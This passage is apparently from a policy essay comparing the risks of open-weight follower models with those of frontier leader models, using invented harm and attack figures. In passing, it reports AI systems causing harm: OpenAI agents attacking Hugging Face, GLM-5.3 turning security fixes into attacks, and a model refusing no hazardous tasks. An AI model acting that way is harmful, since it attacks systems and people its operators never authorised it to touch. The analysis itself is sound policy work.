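A model that is behind the frontier overall can be nearly as capable in a dangerous subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

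### Weights that nobody can recall

When the developer of a closed model discovers a flaw, it can fix the model for everyone at once. A developer that has released the weights can publish a corrected version, but people have to choose to install it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, and attackers have no reason to do so.

This can make the follower more harmful than the leader in the invented example, even if the follower never gains a customer. Suppose both models' failures come from flaws that their developers discover after a month. The leader fixes its model, so its total harm stops at $10 million. The follower can't fix the copies people have downloaded. If people keep using them, they go on causing $2 million of harm a month, and the follower's total passes the leader's in the sixth month.

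A follower might reply that its model adds little danger beyond that of models people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added danger "marginal risk" and suggests it as one way to judge open models, but warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 63%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release had made little difference.

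Open weights also have safety benefits. Anyone can study the model, including researchers a closed developer would never give access to, and they may find flaws that its developer missed. Defenders can use it too. According to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in SaferAI's test, and the same lack of refusals may have made it useful for analyzing an attack. If the headline is accurate, a follower's poorly safeguarded model helped contain damage from a leader's model.

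If researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open model, the developer can avoid it in the next version, but the finding may also show attackers how to exploit the copies already in circulation. Developers could get much of the benefit of public study with less of the danger by giving outside researchers access to the weights before releasing them to everyone.

### What defenders can do with the delay

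More importantly, by the time a follower's model arrives, defenders may have had months to prepare with help from the leader's model. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organizations it invites to Project Glasswing, a defensive security program, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those organizations can find and fix weaknesses in their software before most attackers have a comparable tool.

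But the delay in cybersecurity has been shrinking. AISI warns that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, The Decoder reports. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that organizations need to get ready and that the debate over restricting the leaders' models hardly matters any more. The second claim goes too far, because even a few months are valuable to a company, but only if it uses them to fix its systems.

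The attack example gives a rough idea of how fast defenders would have to work. Suppose they steadily reduce the number of attacks that would succeed without safeguards, starting from 100 a month when the leader releases its model. The follower releases an unprotected model four months later.

| Time defenders take to halve the danger | Successful attacks a month when the follower releases its model |
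|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 |
| 2 months | 25 |
| 6 months | 63 |
| 12 months | 79 |

The leader's protected model allowed five attacks a month when it was new. The follower's model would be no worse on arrival only if defenders had halved the danger slightly faster than once a month. These figures are invented, but the result depends mostly on how much better the leader's safeguards are. If those safeguards stopped only half of all attacks, defenders would need to halve the danger only once in the four months.

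The most certain part of the case against followers is that no one can recall open weights. The resulting harm is far less certain because it depends on how long an old ability stays dangerous. Browser makers can send most of their users a security fix within days, although GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks before they had reached everyone. Hospitals and factories may run outdated software for years. Protection against biological weapons probably improves even more slowly, since it can require new vaccines, equipment and trained staff. A follower's model that gave substantial help with such weapons could be almost as dangerous if released four months after the leader's as if released on the same day.
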